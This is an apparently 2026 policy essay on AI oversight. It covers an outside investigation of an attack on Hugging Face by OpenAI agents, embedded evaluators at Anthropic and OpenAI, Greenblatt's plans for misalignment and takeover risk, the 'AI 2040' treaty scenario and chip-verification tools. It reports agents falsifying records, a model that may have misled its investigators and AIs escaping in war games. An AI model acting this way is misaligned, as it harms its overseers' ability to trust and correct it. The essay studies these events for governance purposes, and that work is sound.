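- Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, and the investigators couldn't rule out larger changes that they had missed.
- They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't be sure it hadn't misled them.

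The agreement also excluded some of the questions a regulator would most want answered. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI had to agree to the scope, so more time or better tools wouldn't have filled those gaps.

Within three weeks of the report's release on 26 August, Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR went on to investigate the break-ins by Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Guide. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It is hard to know how much of this resulted from the investigation,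 since the attack was public knowledge by mid-July. But without the investigation, people would have had to rely on OpenAI's account for most of what happened among the agents.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator has access comparable to an employee's and can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains. An ordinary external evaluator might get only a few days with a nearly finished model.

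By mid-November, the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Models' behaviour and safeguards | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
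| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a Risk Report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models; mostly pre-approved staff |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish its findings |
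| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring | Two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Covers tests used late in training |

METR has the strongest terms at Anthropic. Six of its staff have company computers, desks and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the company can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

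Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work with its rivals, though it may share them when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR's other experts to catch the team's mistakes.

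Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners are backed by a regulator's legal powers and a bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. The company admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic.

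OpenAI's assessors can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems when an assessment needs them. The company's rules, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes. But critics say the access is much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

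OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. They may, but employees with concerns have good reason to be careful in the meantime. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed that. Whoever is right, evaluators won't learn much from interviews if staff think it is dangerous to talk to them.

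The funding varies too. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on individual donors, foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations, however, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

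### Does depending on access weaken criticism?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone of their draft in response to its comments. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But according to Reuters, they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

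An honest evaluator can soften its criticism without any threat from the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blunt report of an alarming finding is worth 10 points to the public, a softer report 7, and future access 40. The evaluator thinks it has a 30% chance of losing access after a blunt report and a 5% chance after a soft one. The blunt report then has an expected value of 10 − (0.3 × 40) = −2, and the soft one 7 − (0.05 × 40) = 5. Even an evaluator that cared only about the public would choose the soft report, unless its access were guaranteed.

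This reasoning can apply to every report, since there is always a later one to protect. The 40 points may also be too high, because the evaluator would have the same reason to soften its future reports.

METR's behaviour in November is evidence on the other side. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research, an awkward finding for a company about to list its shares. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra then said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic announced five days after the assessment that it had met the threshold. METR evidently felt free to say something unwelcome, but it is the best-known evaluator and the hardest to replace. A new organisation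 with one contract might be more cautious, and outsiders would not see what it left out.

Proposed remedies deal with different kinds of dependence.

**Legal access rights** would stop a company from punishing critics by withdrawing their access. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to give researchers access to data in some circumstances, as the US Commerce Department's NTIA notes. A similar law for AI could let a regulator approve qualified evaluators and order developers to give them access. American air-crash investigators have a similar power to demand evidence without the airline's consent, and their recommendations carry weight even though they aren't binding. Until such a law exists, companies could let an independent body manage researchers' access, as Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) proposes.

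**Safe harbours** would help researchers outside AI companies. Testing a public model requires an account, which the company can close if the tests look like misuse. The company could also sue the researcher for breaking its terms of service. Under a safe harbour, the company promises not to ban or sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow certain rules. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* found that existing protections mostly covered traditional security research, such as work on unauthorised account access. Some companies, including Anthropic and Meta, also kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. A safe harbour would require little from companies and would help universities most, but it wouldn't give researchers access to unreleased models.

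**Pooled funding** would help most with arrangements like Accenture's. METR already takes no company money, and it still needs permission to enter.

Evaluators can also protect each other by insisting on the same minimum terms. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the evaluators' open letter, which calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. If every good evaluator refused weaker terms, a developer couldn't easily replace a critical evaluator with a more obliging one. As with a union, though, the developer can still give the work to a consulting firm that hasn't signed.

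### When should a centre keep its findings secret?

Centres sometimes have good reason not to publish everything, even if no company objects. A report on a weakness in a developer's safeguards may help an attacker before it helps anyone else. To reduce this risk, computer security researchers usually tell the system's owner privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish.

METR did something similar after one of its staff tested Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents in March. Anthropic received a 26-page report, while some METR staff saw only a redacted version, according to METR (2026). METR published more detailed findings in May. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also provide for a disclosure period before publication. Such a period should have a fixed end, because otherwise a company could keep a finding secret by not fixing the problem.

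Deciding what to do with a finding is harder when it could speed up other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in November for this reason, but outsiders need some of the same details to judge whether METR's conclusion is right.

METR published its main conclusions with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see how much they have to take on trust. A second evaluator with the same access could check the hidden evidence and say whether it agreed, without revealing anything that would help a competitor.

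## How should a plan change with the political will behind it?

Political will differs between actors and can change within weeks. Anthropic's executives agreed to let METR see evidence that the company withholds from the public, but they could have refused or offered more. A plan that suits one level of political will may be useless at another. A plan for a ten-year slowdown doesn't help four worried engineers at a company that won't delay a release by a day. If a president is willing to negotiate a treaty, a plan written for those engineers would waste that willingness.

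In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, sets out five levels of political will with a plan for each. He focuses on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their developers didn't intend. He wants to prevent a takeover, in which such systems seize control from people.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What to do with the time |
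|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and let AI improve slowly, under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety while the US holds its lead |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over to AI quickly, even if the arrangements are "janky" |
| D | A small team in a company with little interest | Very little | Use limited computing power to get safety research done and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
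| E | Hardly anybody | None | Build political will |

The handover means letting AI systems take over work that people can no longer do fast enough, including safety research. People then have to trust systems whose work they can't fully check. Under Plan A they could test for years whether that trust is justified, while the company in Plan C has only as much time as its lead over less careful rivals gives it. If it is six months ahead, it can spend five months on safety and still be first.

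Greenblatt first estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He has since said that political will would probably reduce the risk by much less than those figures imply. He now puts the risk under Plan A at about 19%, or roughly half that if governments carry out the plan almost perfectly. Nobody can check such numbers, but the revision makes sense, because governments might sign a strong agreement and then hire too few inspectors.

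Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes companies' leaders and staff the most important people to help or persuade. That is reasonable if strong international cooperation is unlikely. But this conclusion mostly takes the level of political will as given, and raising political will is the main job only in Plan E. Someone who could make Plan A much more likely should probably work on that instead.

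### "AI 2040: Plan A"

"AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is the most complete plan that assumes high political will. The group's earlier scenario, "AI 2027", ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. The new one is a recommendation, written as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments step in and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

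The plan letters in "AI 2040" don't quite match Greenblatt's. Its Plan B includes sabotaging Chinese AI projects, and it adds a Plan S, which stops the creation of new models altogether. From here on, Plans B, C and D are Greenblatt's.

The agreement has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes three steps:

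1. The US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the makers' customer records help to trace the rest. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect what the other is doing.

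Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training models in these data centres, below a capability limit that both countries raise together. They would have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations and the model weights would stay private.

In the story, the two governments make the deal in 2029 and allow faster training in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI that matches the best human experts. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres, where other AIs and people watch them, and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. If alignment is still unsolved by 2040, the pause can continue.

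The pause is meant to be temporary, though. Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that the deal would collapse. The US–Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted for decades but lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. By the project's estimate, a secret effort using the missing 1.5% of chips could also become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and training methods improve, a dangerous model may eventually need so little hardware that inspectors can't find it.

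If the deal collapsed after a few years, the situation would be worse than before the deal, because the US and China would both have built many more data centres. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 but might be a month away by 2033. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. The US could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its new ones in Canada, so that each side could seize the other's without bombing its home territory.

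The interviewer raised an objection from Tom Davidson, another researcher, that China might cheat on a deal and bet that the US wouldn't dare respond. If the US destroyed China's data centres, China would destroy America's, and by then both economies would depend on them. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen when the danger seems moderate, but he thinks countries would still act if they expected to lose everything. He also thinks that even a failed deal would have slowed progress for several years.

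Davidson would limit the number of chips and let software improve, so that after a collapse everybody would first have to build more data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but points out that a country can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. Extra computing power would also help if the safest way to build AI turned out to be ten times less efficient. Davidson's version doesn't depend on leaders being willing to destroy data centres, so it looks safer to anyone who doubts they would.

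### Which verification tools exist?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to working. Five of them are for monitoring.

| Tool | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now | They don't cover chips that a developer runs itself |
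| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are running | Usable now for rough detection | A climate simulation can look like AI training |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Near term | A customer can split a job between several providers |
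| Meters inside the chips | How much computing each chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |

The classifying software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but in data centres where nobody was trying to fool it. Two governments that distrust each other can't assume that neither will try.

Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. They include the meters, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits by itself. The meters alone would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more to spread widely enough. If work had started in April 2026, when the paper came out, they would be ready between late 2031 and 2034, too late for a deal in 2029.

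"AI 2040" partly avoids this problem by moving the chips to places where people can inspect them. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment for such data centres would take one or two years, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. But the remote off-switches have to be in the chips themselves, so in its first years the deal would probably have to rely on data centres in other countries to be reversible at all.

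Finding the chips may also be harder than "AI 2040" assumes. The Institute for Progress expects 7% of China's advanced computing power to come from smuggled chips, more than four times the share that "AI 2040" allows to stay hidden. Some of those chips will be in big data centres that inspectors can spot. But Kokotajlo himself worries that smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides wanted, because China might truthfully say it doesn't know where all its chips are and the US wouldn't believe it.

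Ansari argues that the hardware only has to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because nobody can make it completely tamper-proof. This standard is easier to meet, but it means that verification can only expose tampering, and somebody with enough political will must then respond.

### Is the deal realistic?

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be about a 15% chance of catastrophe. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In Axios' *First look* (2026), he says it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

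His second reply is that political limits can change very quickly. The US and the Soviet Union became allies after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, though an alliance had seemed impossible before. His team has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In a number of them, the US and China suddenly agreed to shut down their data centres, often after an AI had escaped, but usually too late. In the ten or so games that began with both governments interested in a deal like Plan A, outcomes were much better on average. War games are weak evidence of how real presidents would act, especially when the organisers write the starting conditions.

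China has a reason to accept the deal, since it is behind the US and the deal would make American research public. In return, the US would keep more computing power. Kokotajlo says China's leaders probably won't agree while they believe that waiting helps them, and he suspects that the US, being ahead, is less likely than China to want a deal.

The timing seems a more serious problem than the diplomacy. "AI 2040" starts its deal in 2029, but its lead author, Kokotajlo, thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. By his estimate, there is about an even chance that the deal would come too late to serve its purpose.

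Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events, partly because of criticism from the researcher Richard Ngo. He would now have the US regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. For example, a law could limit companies to using 20% of their computing power for research and training, compared with perhaps half today, and make them use the rest to serve customers. Kokotajlo guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He thinks it would slow China too, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. He also thinks officials could check compliance without much expertise. Such a law is a better first step than a treaty because it can start sooner and is useful even if China refuses to match it.

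### Would the deal concentrate power?

A president who helps decide which AI research is safe gains a great deal of power, as do the two governments that run the agreement. Kokotajlo replies that Plan A would spread power more widely than a race would. In a race, AI would speed up its own improvement so much that a six-month lead could make one company far more powerful than everybody else. At a slower pace, that lead would matter much less. Published training records would also make it harder for a president or chief executive to build secret loyalties into a model. Each country would regulate its own companies, so there would be no single world regulator.

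These replies address the fear of a secret coup well but the fear of an open one less well, because everybody may know what a president is doing and still be unable to stop it. In one of the team's own games based on Plan A, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

Other countries would also have limited influence. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would get data centres and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules. Around 2040, governments would give trusted AIs the final say over matters like nuclear weapons, while people kept control of ordinary policy. Whether that is fair depends on who chose the AIs' values.

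Kokotajlo most fears that regulators will approve something dangerous. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post imagines a 200-person American agency receiving complaints about bias, persuasion and a data centre harming fish. Meanwhile, an Indian company's new training method spreads to its rivals before anyone has decided whether it is dangerous. The critic would rather destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips, because officials can count machines far more easily than they can judge algorithms.

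One author replied that the critic's plan might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main drawback is that a secret project would face no competition if everyone else had stopped. Anyone with little confidence in regulators has good reason to prefer it, though it would need even more political will at the start.

### A playbook, or several plans at once

Greenblatt matches a plan to each level of political will, and "AI 2040" works out the plan for one level in detail. Karnofsky argued in 2023 for a "playbook", a set of measures that each improve the odds in many situations. His playbook included alignment research, standards and monitoring, better security, and AI companies that succeed while being careful. He hoped careful actors would come to outnumber careless ones and slow or stop them, which doesn't depend on a single decision by a president to act.

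A playbook of generally useful measures suits an actor that doesn't know how much political will there will be. Protecting model weights from theft, for example, helps a company that wants to keep its lead, a government that wants to extend that lead, and two governments that want to enforce a limit on AI development. But some measures are nearly worthless alone. Inspecting half of the world's large data centres achieves little if companies can train their most dangerous models in the other half. A playbook won't produce a whole agreement, so somebody still has to design one.

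"Breadth-first" planning means preparing several approaches that rely on different assumptions, so that one mistake doesn't ruin everything. A single detailed plan can depend on a chain of assumptions. "AI 2040" needs at least five: China agrees, inspectors find the chips, regulators recognise dangerous research, the deal survives several elections, and alignment turns out to be solvable in time. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third. Two independent approaches with a 40% chance each would give a 64% chance that at least one works.

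The approaches are rarely that independent. If AI research speeds up much more than expected, the treaty, the new law and the company's careful handover could all fail at once. Splitting a small staff between four plans may also leave all four half-finished. A government has enough people to prepare several, but a research centre with ten staff should probably work on one component that several plans need, such as equipment for monitoring data centres.

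### Outside testing under Plans A to D

Outside testing before release could be part of any of these plans, but its purpose changes with the political will available.

| Plan | Who makes the test happen | What the testers examine | After an alarming result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | A few employees who persuade their managers | A finished model, for a few days | The employees argue for a fix |
| C | The company's leaders | Unreleased models, training and safeguards | The company waits until its lead runs out |
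| B | The US government | Every leading American developer's models, with help from intelligence agencies | The government blocks the model |
| A | Governments in both countries | Training records and models on both sides | Both countries stop that line of research |

Suppose a thorough test takes three months. Under Plan C, a company with a two-month lead would lose it before the results arrived. A company with a nine-month lead could test three models, one after another, but would then have no time left to fix what the testers found, so it should test while it trains and save its lead for the repairs. Under Plan B, one to three years would allow four to 12 such tests in a row.

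The team in Plan D needs tests that take days, use little computing power and produce results that a busy executive will understand. It may achieve most by recording clear evidence that a regulator or more willing managers could use later. Testing only before release is also a poor fit for Plans A and B, since governments willing to carry out those plans would want to examine a model before its developer used it to build the next one.

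At the end of 2026, testing in the US is between Plans D and C, because some evaluators have inside access but no law makes a company wait for their results.

### Does preparing a weaker plan make a stronger one less likely?

Preparing for Plan D might make people comfortable with it. Executives who can point to a safety team with its own tests may find it easier to refuse a delay, and legislators may decide that the companies are already handling the problem. Similarly, in the earlier expected-value model, a disclosure rule could reduce the chances of a later licence.

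How much this matters depends on how likely the stronger plan was. Suppose the world will end up with either Plan A or Plan D, and that Greenblatt's original risk estimates of 7% and 45% apply. Suppose also that preparation would cut the risk under Plan D to 40% (this figure and the chances below are invented).

- If Plan A has a 10% chance, the overall risk without preparation is 41.2%. With preparation it is at most 40%, even if preparing for Plan D destroys every hope of Plan A.
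- If Plan A has a 30% chance, the overall risk without preparation is 33.6%. Preparation then helps only if the chance of Plan A stays above about 19%.

With Greenblatt's newer figure for Plan A, that last threshold falls to about 13%. The fear that fallback plans will weaken ambition is therefore a strong reason against them only for someone who thinks Plan A is fairly likely and expects preparing them to seriously damage it.

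The type of preparation matters more than the general attitude. Testers, incident reports and records of where chips are would be useful under any of the plans, so they make a stronger plan easier to adopt. Preparing to beat China may have the opposite effect. Kokotajlo thinks American export controls have probably made cooperation less likely by souring relations and encouraging the smuggling that makes chips hard to trace. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. Sabotaging Chinese projects, as in the AI Futures Project's version of Plan B, would presumably do far more damage to any later talks.

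The duty to publish a safety framework and follow it became state law, but the pledge to pause didn't. A modest plan can therefore lead to a stronger one that still lacks the most important part.

An actor can reduce this danger by writing the next step into the modest plan. A company that adopts voluntary tests could announce in advance which result would make it support a compulsory pause. A legislature could pass a disclosure rule that becomes a licensing requirement after a defined kind of incident, unless legislators vote to stop it. Opponents would fight the clause, but a requirement already in law would take effect sooner than one that needed a new bill during a crisis.

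### How incidents changed political will in 2026

Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. In 2026, after a scare, several actors did accept things they had previously resisted.

The Trump administration moved first, issuing a June order on voluntary testing in response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Kokotajlo also points to an order that used export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model, because officials feared that users could trick it into ignoring its safeguards. He finds this encouraging as evidence that a government can reverse itself quickly. The export-control order is also a warning, because a government acting in a hurry will use whatever power is available, and export controls were designed for another purpose.

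The attack on Hugging Face in July changed companies more than governments. The outside investigation and OpenAI's first pause were direct responses to it. The promises to embed evaluators and the White House Accord came soon afterwards, but rapid progress in AI and an approaching election may also have contributed to them.

The shift in Congress came later, and the Democrats' victory in November was another cause. A plan that relied only on incidents would not have accounted for the election, even though everybody knew its date.

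None of this amounts to Plan A or even Plan B. The June order and the Accord are both voluntary, and Trump still opposes global regulation of AI. Anthropic's six-week delay is the closest thing to Plan C, because a leading company is giving up some of its lead for safety work without a new incident forcing it to. Six weeks is still shorter than the two months at the bottom of Greenblatt's range.

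The changes also came at very different speeds. OpenAI agreed to an investigation within about two weeks of learning that its agents were responsible, while Congress had passed none of the bills for mandatory safety reviews almost five months after the attack. Someone preparing for the next incident should therefore have a short agreement ready for companies to sign within the first two weeks, and a complete bill with sponsors for the months afterwards. The chip meters in Ansari's list need at least five years, so they can't be ready in time unless somebody pays for the work before an incident.
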